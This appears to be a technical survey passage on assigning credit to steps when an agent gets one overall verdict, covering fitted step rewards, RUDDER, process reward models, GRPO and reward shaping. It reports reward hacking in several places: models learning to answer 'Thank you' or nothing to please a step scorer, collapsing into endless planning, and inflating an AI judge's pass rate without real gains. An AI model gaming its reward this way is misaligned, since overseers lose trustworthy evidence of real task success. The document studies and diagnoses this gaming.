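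In longer episodes that pass only if every step succeeds, the fitted weight for a step is the probability that all the other steps succeed. If each of 20 steps succeeds or fails on a coin flip, the fitted reward for a correct step is about two millionths of a point. With coin-flip data and H steps, the fit explains H/(2^H − 1) of the variance in the verdicts, which is 67% for two steps, 27% for four and 0.002% for twenty. If each of the twenty steps succeeds 95% of the time, the fit explains 59%, because most failed episodes then contain a single mistake and the number of mistakes predicts the verdict better.

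For the verdict "the two steps agree", the weights are 2q − 1 and 2p − 1. At p = q = 0.5 both weights are zero, so the fitted total is 0.5 for every episode and the agent learns nothing.

### Why refitting can help

If the steps succeed independently, the fitted weights are the gradient of the pass rate. For the verdict "both steps succeed", the pass rate is pq, so a small increase in p raises it by q times as much, and a small increase in q raises it by p times as much. The same holds for any verdict on independent pass/fail steps. Each step's weight is the average verdict when that step succeeds minus the average when it fails, which is also how fast the average verdict rises with the step's success rate.

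The fitted rewards are therefore a correct guide to which small changes in the policy that produced the data would raise the true pass rate. An agent can keep raising that rate by repeatedly making a small change, collecting new episodes and refitting the rewards, much as Hazan and colleagues' changing rewards move an agent towards a balanced occupancy.

A frozen reward loses this advantage. Suppose the data come from an agent with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, so that a correct first step earns 0.2 and a correct second step earns 0.9. These rewards correctly favor improving the second step. But they also give a total of 0.82 to a policy that gets the first step right half the time and the second always, and 0.81 to one that gets each right 90% of the time. The true pass rates are 50% and 81%. Refitting on episodes from the better policy would rank the two policies correctly.

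The damage can be worse when an episode passes only if its two steps agree, meaning both succeed or both fail. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, 48% of episodes pass, and the fitted weights are −0.2 for the first step and 0.2 for the second. An agent that fully maximizes these fixed rewards always fails the first step and succeeds at the second, so its pass rate falls to zero. If the agent instead changes a little at a time and the weights are refitted after each change, both success rates move to 50%, where the weights are zero. A slight imbalance can then push both rates up or both down, and in either case the steps come to agree.

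Refitting can fail if the policy changes too much at once. Suppose the agent switches to the patch, but with a 1% chance of the opposite result at each module. The new weights are 0.01 and 0.99, so the rewrite scores 0.39 and the patch scores almost nothing, and the agent switches to the rewrite. In the rewrite's episodes, the modules always succeed or fail together, so the data don't determine how to divide the credit between them. If the fit divides it equally, each module gets a weight of 0.5. The patch then scores 0.5 and the rewrite 0.4, so the agent switches back to the patch.

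The same mathematics applies to teams of agents that share one reward and learn a joint value as a sum of individual values. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) study this case in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*. If the agents choose independently in the data, the fitted value of an agent's action is the average outcome over what its teammates did, minus a baseline. The learning algorithm also uses the future values from each fit to compute the next one. Wang and colleagues show that this process can diverge without limit on a fixed dataset, but converges near the optimal values if the data come from the current policy and the process starts close enough.

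### What a curve over the sum can repair

A designer can fit a logistic curve to the verdicts instead of a straight line. If the verdict is "both steps succeed", the score 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 15 is −15, −5 or 5 for zero, one or two successes. The logistic function turns these scores into pass probabilities of almost 0, 0.7% and 99.3%, and larger weights bring them as close to the true verdicts as the designer likes. The predicted pass rates are 0.7% for the patch and 39.7% for the rewrite, which is the right order.

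However, the agent has to maximize the predicted pass probability, not the underlying score. The patch has an average score of −5 and the rewrite has 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 15 = −7, so an agent that treats the weights as step rewards chooses the patch, the same mistake as before.

A logistic curve fitted to a sum of step rewards cannot represent the verdict "the two steps agree". Suppose the score is b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1. Both agreeing episodes would have to score above some threshold and both disagreeing ones below it, which is impossible because each pair of scores adds up to 2b + w₁ + w₂. With equal numbers of all four combinations, the best logistic fit predicts 50% for every episode. The designer needs a feature that compares the steps, or a model whose score for the second step depends on the first.

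### Which redistribution methods are exposed?

How badly a method can go wrong depends on whether a step's reward can use the history and whether the rewards must add up to the true verdict. Both are true in *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018). An LSTM reads the episode and predicts the final return at every step. Each step's reward is the change in this prediction, as in the telescoping sum described earlier. After the last step, the agent receives a final reward that makes the total equal the actual return. Even a poor LSTM therefore leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, although its errors can slow learning.

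This guarantee depends on Arjona-Medina and colleagues' assumption that the state already records what the final reward depends on. Suppose the verdict requires two independent steps to succeed, each with a 50% chance, and the state doesn't record the first result. The second step earns 0.5 for success and −0.5 for failure if the first step succeeded, and 0 either way if the first step failed. An agent that can't tell these histories apart sees average rewards of 0.25 for success and −0.25 for failure. The difference of 0.5 equals the step's weight in the additive fit, so the rewards must be refitted as the agent's policy changes, as with any additive rewards.

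In one of Arjona-Medina and colleagues' test tasks, an agent must visit a time bomb to have a chance of a bonus at the end, but each step towards the bomb carries a small penalty. RUDDER learned this faster than every method they compared it with, for every length of delay. The evidence from 52 Atari games is weaker. The agent's final score was higher with RUDDER in 29 games and with the baseline in 23, a split that could easily be due to chance, though they report larger gains in games with long delays. Atari scores are also sums of points, so these games don't test holistic verdicts.

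Randomized return decomposition is directly affected when a verdict is not a sum of step rewards, because it fits a sum of Markov step rewards to the verdict by least squares. To save computation, *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* samples K of an episode's T steps, adds their predicted rewards, multiplies the sum by T/K and compares the result with the verdict. Its experiments on simulated robots sampled 64 of up to 1,000 steps. On average, this sampling adds a penalty to the loss for predicted rewards that vary within an episode, and the penalty shrinks as K grows.

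With K = 1 and episodes of equal length, the fitted reward for a step is the average verdict of the episodes that contain it, divided by T. If two steps each succeed independently half the time and both must succeed, each success gets a reward of 0.25 and each failure gets 0. The patch scores 0.25 and the rewrite 0.2, so the agent again chooses the wrong one. With K = T, the method is the same as the ordinary fit derived above, and the agent makes the same choice.

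The method refits during training, but it draws on up to a million past steps, many of them from older policies, so its weights can lag behind the current policy. In every experiment, the verdict was the sum of the environment's rewards. The method generally beat its competitors, including RUDDER, but those results don't show how well it handles holistic verdicts.

Xiao and Jiao (2025), in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, criticize earlier methods for typically treating step rewards as independent. Their own method gives each step a probability distribution of rewards instead of a single number. But the distribution depends only on that step's state and action, so the expected total is still a sum of expected step rewards.

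A model that reads the whole episode still falls short if it ignores the order of the steps. The transformer in *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) has an option to encode each step's position, but it was off in the experiments. Without it, the model treats an episode as an unordered collection of steps and can't distinguish "test, then edit" from "edit, then test". The paper suggests turning the option on for non-Markovian rewards.

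*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2021) studies "past-invariant" verdicts, for which the past never changes which of two continuations is better. Sums are past-invariant, and so is the square of a total of non-negative points. "The two steps agree" and the all-success verdict are not, for the reasons given earlier.

When outcomes are uncertain, the ranking of actions can depend on the past. Suppose the verdict is the square of the total points, and the agent can take a certain 2 points or an even chance of 0 or 3. With no points so far, the gamble is better, averaging 4.5 against 4 for the certain option. With 10 points already, the certain option is better, giving 144 against an average of 134.5 for the gamble.

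The practical version of the method estimates an episode's value as the sum of a term for the history and a term for the current state and action. This avoids a problem with ordinary value estimates, which mix up the effects of different earlier actions when the data come from several policies. But it rules out any interaction between the history and the current action, so the second term, which guides the policy, has the same weakness as an additive fit.

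Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, used a model with the same general form as the Preference Transformer, in which each reward depends on the history and has a weight that depends on the whole segment. They trained simulated robots on four kinds of numerical verdict, each given once per segment. The table shows the results for a four-legged robot, with delays of 25 to 200 steps and three runs per method. The equal-weight transformer also takes several steps as input, but adds their rewards with equal weight.

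| Verdict on a segment | Randomized return decomposition | Equal-weight transformer | Tang and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of step rewards | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Sum of squared step rewards, keeping their signs | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Square of the sum, keeping its sign | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Softened maximum | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Each row uses a different scale, so scores can only be compared within a row. The second verdict is also additive, because each squared step reward is itself a step reward. The advantage of Tang and colleagues' model in that row must therefore have some other cause, which makes it harder to credit its advantage in the last two rows to its handling of holistic verdicts. The square of the sum is the best evidence that this handling helps, since the score more than doubles. For the softened maximum, the gap of 0.06 is smaller than the standard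 deviation of either result. The learned weights are still informative, because they stayed near 1 when the verdict was a sum and peaked at the highest-reward steps when it was a maximum.

When a language model writes an answer, the state normally contains all the text so far, so a reward for the next piece can depend on the full history. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) and *RED* (2024) both spread a single score for a finished text over its tokens, the small units of text the model produces. The first paper's method does not change which policy is best. *RED* reports consistent improvements in question answering, summarization, and making answers helpful and harmless, compared with training on the final score.

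*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) applies RUDDER's idea to the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. It divides the reasoning into segments and credits each one with the change in two probabilities, that of the reference answer and that of a reference solution. The model that wrote the reasoning supplies both probabilities, so the method needs no second model and no extra text.

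The weak point is the prediction of success, which counts only the reference solutions and so misses the probability of reaching a correct answer any other way. If a segment commits the model to a valid but different proof, the reference solution becomes less likely and the segment may lose credit. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates could be "nonsensical" when a problem has several very different solutions, but they expect this to be rare in mathematics.

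### Adding step scores or taking the worst one

The clearest evidence from language models comes from process reward models, which are neural networks that score each step of a solution. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on human labels of which steps were correct. Researchers often choose among finished solutions by comparing their lowest step scores, since one error can invalidate a proof. In reinforcement learning, they usually add the scores up instead.

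Suppose the four steps of a failed solution score 0.8, 0.9, −0.6 and 0.5. Summation credits each step with its own score plus all later ones, which gives 1.6, 0.8, −0.1 and 0.5. The opening steps get the most credit even though the solution failed. Cheng and colleagues instead give the lowest score, −0.6, to every step up to and including the worst, and 0 to the steps after it. In practice they soften this rule by multiplying each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores.

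They trained a 7-billion-parameter math model and averaged its scores on five benchmarks, using the best saved version from each successful run.

| Training signal | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 39.5 |
| Step scores, added up | About 30 by training step 80 |
| Step scores, worst step | 49.3 |
| Correct final answers only | 48.3 |
| Worst step, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

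Training on the sum of step rewards collapsed at training step 25. The process reward model scored planning steps higher than attempts at a solution, so the language model learned to plan and never solve the problem. Training on the lowest step reward stayed stable for more than 200 training steps and matched the accuracy of training on final answers in about 30% as many training steps.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the aggregation rule. A sum can grow with the number of steps while a minimum can't, so the collapse may have had as much to do with length as with ignoring the weakest step. Training on the mean score would help separate these explanations. In the table's best result, almost all of the improvement comes from one benchmark, where adding correct answers raised the score from 60.0 to 82.5. The average on the other four rose only from 45.4 to 46.0.

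The worst-step formula can also give a weaker step more credit than a stronger one when all scores are positive. If the first step scores 0.5, a second step that scores 0.2 is the worst and gets a credit of 0.2, but one that scores 0.9 comes after the worst and gets 0. Crediting each step with the change in the running minimum, as described earlier, gives −0.3 and 0, which is the right order.

The better rule still didn't make the step scores safe to maximize. When Cheng and colleagues trained on these scores alone, the model eventually learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave such openings high scores even though no solution followed. Training stayed stable when they also checked the final answer for a tenth of the problems.

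### How to check for misfit

A designer can fit two models to the same verdicts, one additive and one that uses the history, and compare their errors on new episodes. In Early and colleagues' Key task, described earlier, the additive model did clearly worse. Comparing both models with a constant prediction also matters, because an additive model's error can be tiny when almost every verdict is the same. For example, an all-success verdict on 20 coin-flip steps is almost always 0.

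An additive fit can be nearly exact for the old policy and misleading for the next, so a low error on new episodes from the old policy isn't enough. The designer should collect fresh verdicts on episodes from the agent trained on the fitted rewards. As the Key task showed, accurate totals don't guarantee sensible step rewards. One reason, according to *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, is that there are far fewer verdicts than steps, so some rewards can fit the verdicts well but give the agent little useful guidance.

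The designer can use the interaction test described earlier to look for the cause of a misfit. If verdicts are noisy, the overseer has to judge each of the four combinations of two steps repeatedly. With 100 independent pass/fail verdicts on each combination, the standard error of the interaction is at most 0.1, so an interaction of 0.2 is barely detectable. The designer should choose pairs of steps that plausibly interact, such as a test and the edit that follows it, and keep the other steps correct if the standard might require every step to succeed.

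Hand-made episodes can show whether a more flexible model has learned how the verdict depends on earlier steps. In one of Early and colleagues' tasks, an agent has to spend time in a charging zone before it can earn the full reward elsewhere. They wrote routes in which the agent charged by the right amount or kept charging after the maximum, and checked how the model's memory changed along each route. For a software agent, the designer could take one successful repair and move the test from before the first edit to after it.

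The most direct check is to compare whole policies, because the fitted rewards will be used to choose between them. The designer runs several policies, including the one with the highest fitted total, and compares their average totals with their average verdicts. A few episodes can be enough to reveal a serious misfit. In ten episodes each, the patch never passes, while the rewrite has a 99.4% chance of passing at least once. The designer should repeat the comparison during training, since the two averages can diverge late. When Cheng and colleagues trained on step scores alone, the total score rose after training step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply.

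## Can training use the verdict directly, without step rewards?

An agent can improve without step rewards. It plays some episodes, and training makes the actions in the episodes that pass more likely. This works for any verdict, whether or not it is a sum of step rewards.

Suppose the policy's action probabilities depend on a list of adjustable numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network. If P_θ(τ) is the probability that the policy produces episode τ, the average verdict is

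J(θ) = Σ P_θ(τ) · R(τ),

summed over all possible episodes. Changing θ changes only the probabilities. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇J(θ) = Σ P_θ(τ) · R(τ) · ∇log P_θ(τ) = E[R(τ) · ∇log P_θ(τ)].

P_θ(τ) is the product of the chance of the starting state, the policy's probability of each action and the environment's probability of each next state. Its logarithm is therefore a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because θ doesn't affect them. This leaves

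∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) · (∇log π_θ(a₁) + ∇log π_θ(a₂) + … + ∇log π_θ(a_H))],

where π_θ(a_h) is the probability that the policy gave to action a_h, given what it could see at the time. The REINFORCE algorithm estimates this average from the agent's own episodes, without knowing the dynamics or the rule behind the verdict.

The derivation never assumes that R(τ) is a sum of step rewards. R(τ) remains a single number throughout, and the sum in the last formula comes from the probability of the episode.

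In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a patch that always fixes one of two modules and a rewrite that fixes both 40% of the time. Fitted step rewards favored the patch, even though it never passes. If the agent picks the rewrite with probability p = μ(θ), the gradient of log p is 1 − p. Only rewrites pass, so the formula gives p · 0.4 · (1 − p), which is the slope of the true pass rate, 0.4p. This slope is always positive, so training moves the agent towards the rewrite.

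### Noise and memory

The main drawback is noise, which grows with the length of the episode. Suppose each of H steps succeeds on a coin flip and the verdict is the number of successes. The first step changes the verdict by 1, but the agent receives only the total, which also depends on the random outcomes of the other H − 1 steps.

Subtracting the average verdict from R(τ) removes some of the noise. It doesn't bias the estimate, because the gradients of the log probabilities average to zero. With 20 steps, the subtraction cuts the variance of the estimate for the first step by a factor of 22. The remaining variance is still proportional to H − 1. To reduce the noise to a tenth of the signal, the agent needs about 1,900 episodes for 20 steps and 9,900 for 100 steps. If the agent received a reward for each step, it could ignore the other steps, and this noise would disappear.

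The formula also doesn't help when passes are extremely rare. If every episode so far has failed, the estimate is zero, and the earlier lower bounds for all-success verdicts still apply.

If a policy can't see the history, following the gradient can do no better than the best rule that ignores the history. In the stop-or-gamble example, that rule passes 50% of the time instead of 57%.

Chatterji and colleagues tried REINFORCE on a 10 × 15 grid. In each episode, the agent started at a random place and had 30 moves. It passed only if it was at or next to a randomly placed goal during the last three steps. The policy was a small neural network that took only the coordinates of the agent and the goal as input, and each update used 30 episodes. Across 40 runs, the agents learned to reach the goal and stay there.

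This shows that a single final verdict can be enough to learn from, but the task doesn't test the memory limit. No goal is more than 23 moves away, so an agent without memory can always pass if it walks to the goal and then moves back and forth beside it. Starting places are random, so an untrained agent sometimes starts near the goal, which probably made early passes less rare.

### One score for every step

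Language models largely avoid the memory problem because they choose each piece of text based on the text so far, which makes their policies history-dependent without any special design. An agent that drops old messages or screenshots to save space still has the problem, since it can no longer take into account what they showed.

Many researchers train such agents with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same task, often eight, and attempt i receives the advantage

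A_i = (R_i − group average) / (group standard deviation).

If two of eight attempts pass, each passing attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. Training applies an attempt's advantage to every step in it, so every step of a passing attempt becomes more likely and every step of a failing one less likely. A useless step in a passing attempt gets as much credit as the step that solved the task. Over many attempts, the credit for useless steps averages out to zero if they are equally common in passing and failing attempts.

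Wan and colleagues trained computer-use agents with their AI judge, SeekJudge. They scored each attempt by adding the judge's graded verdict to twice the average of its step scores, then gave every step the same advantage based on that score. For comparison, they trained agents on pass/fail verdicts from programs written to check each task. Across two models and three kinds of desktop task, the agents trained with SeekJudge had a success rate 3.3 percentage points higher on the test tasks, even though success was measured by the checking programs.

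Most of this gain may come from the judge and not from the step scores. For one model on presentation-software tasks, the results were:

| Training signal | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail from the programs | 30.4% |
| Pass/fail from SeekJudge | 35.9% |
| Graded verdict from SeekJudge | 33.6% |
| Graded verdict plus average step score | 38.8% |

Adding the step scores to SeekJudge's own pass/fail verdict gains 2.9 points. Repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so that difference could be due to chance. Wan and colleagues also tried giving each step credit for its own score. The change in success ranged from −10.0 to +10.3 points across the six settings, with no consistent gain.

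This kind of comparison needs both passing and failing attempts. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that all attempts by a model with 1.5 billion parameters failed on 46% of the math problems in one training set and 83% in a harder one. After one pass through the training data, the figures were still 40% and 78%.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Bonuses for intermediate progress could help the agent learn from failed attempts, but they can also change its goal. Suppose a pass is worth 1 point and the agent earns an extra 0.3 for every test it writes. In a four-step repair, it can earn 1.2 points by writing four tests and fixing nothing, which is more than the 1 point for a pass.

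Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe bonuses that avoid this problem. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that indicates how promising each state looks. Moving from s to s′ then earns a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, the bonuses telescope to the final potential minus the starting one. If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, the total is −Φ(s₁), which the agent's actions can't affect. All policies that start from s₁ gain or lose the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

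Ng and colleagues also prove the converse, that any other bonus for moving between states can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They trace several well-known failures to such bonuses. In one, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned rewards for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly.

The potential can also depend on the history, as *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows, so it can be used with holistic verdicts. For the maintainer who requires four correct edits, the potential could be 0.2 for each correct edit so far. An agent that gets the first three right earns 0.2 after each and loses 0.6 at the last step, whether or not the fourth is correct. After adding the verdict, the total reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, as before.

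These bonuses change how the agent learns without changing which behavior is best. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that receives them makes the same updates as one that instead starts with the potential added to its estimates of each action's value. A good potential therefore helps the agent in the same way as good starting estimates.

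The final potential has to be zero so that the last bonus cancels the earlier ones. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes a drawback of this, which is that if only reaching the goal earns a reward, all episodes that miss it end with the same total. The bonuses therefore make no difference in group-relative training with one score per attempt, since eight failed attempts still tie even if some came closer to the goal than others.

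### Paying for verified progress

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives up part of this guarantee to learn from failed attempts. Its agents work in AppWorld, where automatic checks decide whether a task is complete. During training, the method reruns the checks after every turn and rewards the agent with half the change in the share passed. These changes add up to the net change over the attempt, so an attempt's score is the verdict plus half that net change.

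In one task, the agent has to move an alarm to 6:00 and switch off two others. An attempt that only reads the list of alarms scores 0, one that makes two of the three changes scores 0.33, and one that makes all three scores 1.5. GRPO would give the first two attempts the same score. Each turn also gets credit for the verdict and for the progress still to come, so a turn that completes a check gets more credit than the turn after it.

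The table shows the share of test tasks completed by three sizes of model, in billions of parameters, averaged over three training runs.

| Training signal | 4 | 9 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, with GRPO | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
| Verdict only, with the best method for that size | 67.5% | 77.0% | 78.5% |
| Progress added to the score that all turns share | 65.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| Progress also credited to the turn that made it | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |

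The gain comes from crediting progress to the right turn. Adding progress to the shared score doesn't consistently help. The gain shrinks as models get larger and fail less often, and for the two larger models, the lead over the best verdict-only method is within the variation between runs.

A successful attempt always scores more than a failed one. Ma and colleagues prove that the best policies stay the same if some policy can pass every time, but otherwise the agent may give up passes for partial progress. If the rewrite from earlier fixed both modules only 10% of the time, it would score 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 on average. The patch fixes one of the two modules every time and scores 0.25, so the agent would choose the patch and never pass. At the original 40%, the rewrite scores 0.6 and the agent chooses correctly.

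### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO whenever a group contains both passes and fails. If all attempts fail, it switches to the step scores of a process reward model. As in the summation method described earlier, a step's credit includes all later scores, but VeriGate compares it with the average for the group. Here are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over six math benchmarks:

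| Training signal | Average score |
|---|---|
| Verdict only, with GRPO | 24.8 |
| Product of the step scores, without the verdict | 10.0 |
| Credit for each step, without the verdict | 21.7 |
| Verdict, or the product of the step scores if all attempts fail | 26.7 |
| Verdict, or credit for each step if all attempts fail (VeriGate) | 27.8 |

Step scores harm training when they replace the verdict, though they can help when they only fill in for it. When Agrawal and colleagues trained on the product of the step scores alone, those scores rose quickly but the share of correct answers hardly changed.

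VeriGate's reported improvement over GRPO is about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These figures average the percentage gains on each benchmark, which gives great weight to benchmarks with low scores. For the larger model, one of the biggest gains is from 6.67% to 10% on a 30-problem competition, which is one more problem solved. Average scores rose by 3.0 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. An improved version of GRPO that uses only verdicts reached 26.6 with the smaller model, 1.2 points below VeriGate.

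### When are denser signals worth the risk?

The best argument for using the verdict directly is that the agent then has no fitted step rewards to exploit. But this training needs a verdict on every episode. Ma and colleagues' AppWorld training used 50 updates, each with eight attempts at 25 tasks, or 10,000 episodes. A maintainer who spent five minutes on each episode would need more than 800 hours. A program or an AI judge therefore usually has to replace the expert, and the agent can learn to exploit its mistakes.

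Wan and colleagues measured this by checking the same training episodes with both an AI judge and the task programs. With SeekJudge, the pass rate rose 13.7 points by the judge's verdicts and 9.5 by the programs' checks. With another AI judge, the rises were 30.1 and 5.1 points, so most of the apparent improvement in that case was probably not real. Collecting fresh expert verdicts during training, as recommended earlier for fitted rewards, would reveal such a gap.

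Denser signals are most useful when nearly all attempts fail, or when episodes are so long that a single verdict gives little information about any one step. In *RLAnything*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue that long tasks need both kinds of signal. They give each step +1 if the attempt succeeds or −1 if it fails, then add an average step score between −1 and 1. A step in a successful attempt therefore never scores lower than a step in a failed attempt, which limits how far a bad step score can override the verdict.

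The source of the step scores matters too. Ma and colleagues' checks test facts about the apps, while SeekJudge's step scores come from a model that often misses errors. This may be why crediting individual steps helped in AppWorld but not in Wan and colleagues' experiments. *SOLAR-RL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains phone agents by comparing each action with an expert's recorded one and rewarding only the steps before the first invalid action. An agent that takes a different but equally good route could lose credit.

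For standards such as "test first" or the password-file rule, checks would have to use the log of the agent's actions as well as the current state to give useful feedback before the episode ends.
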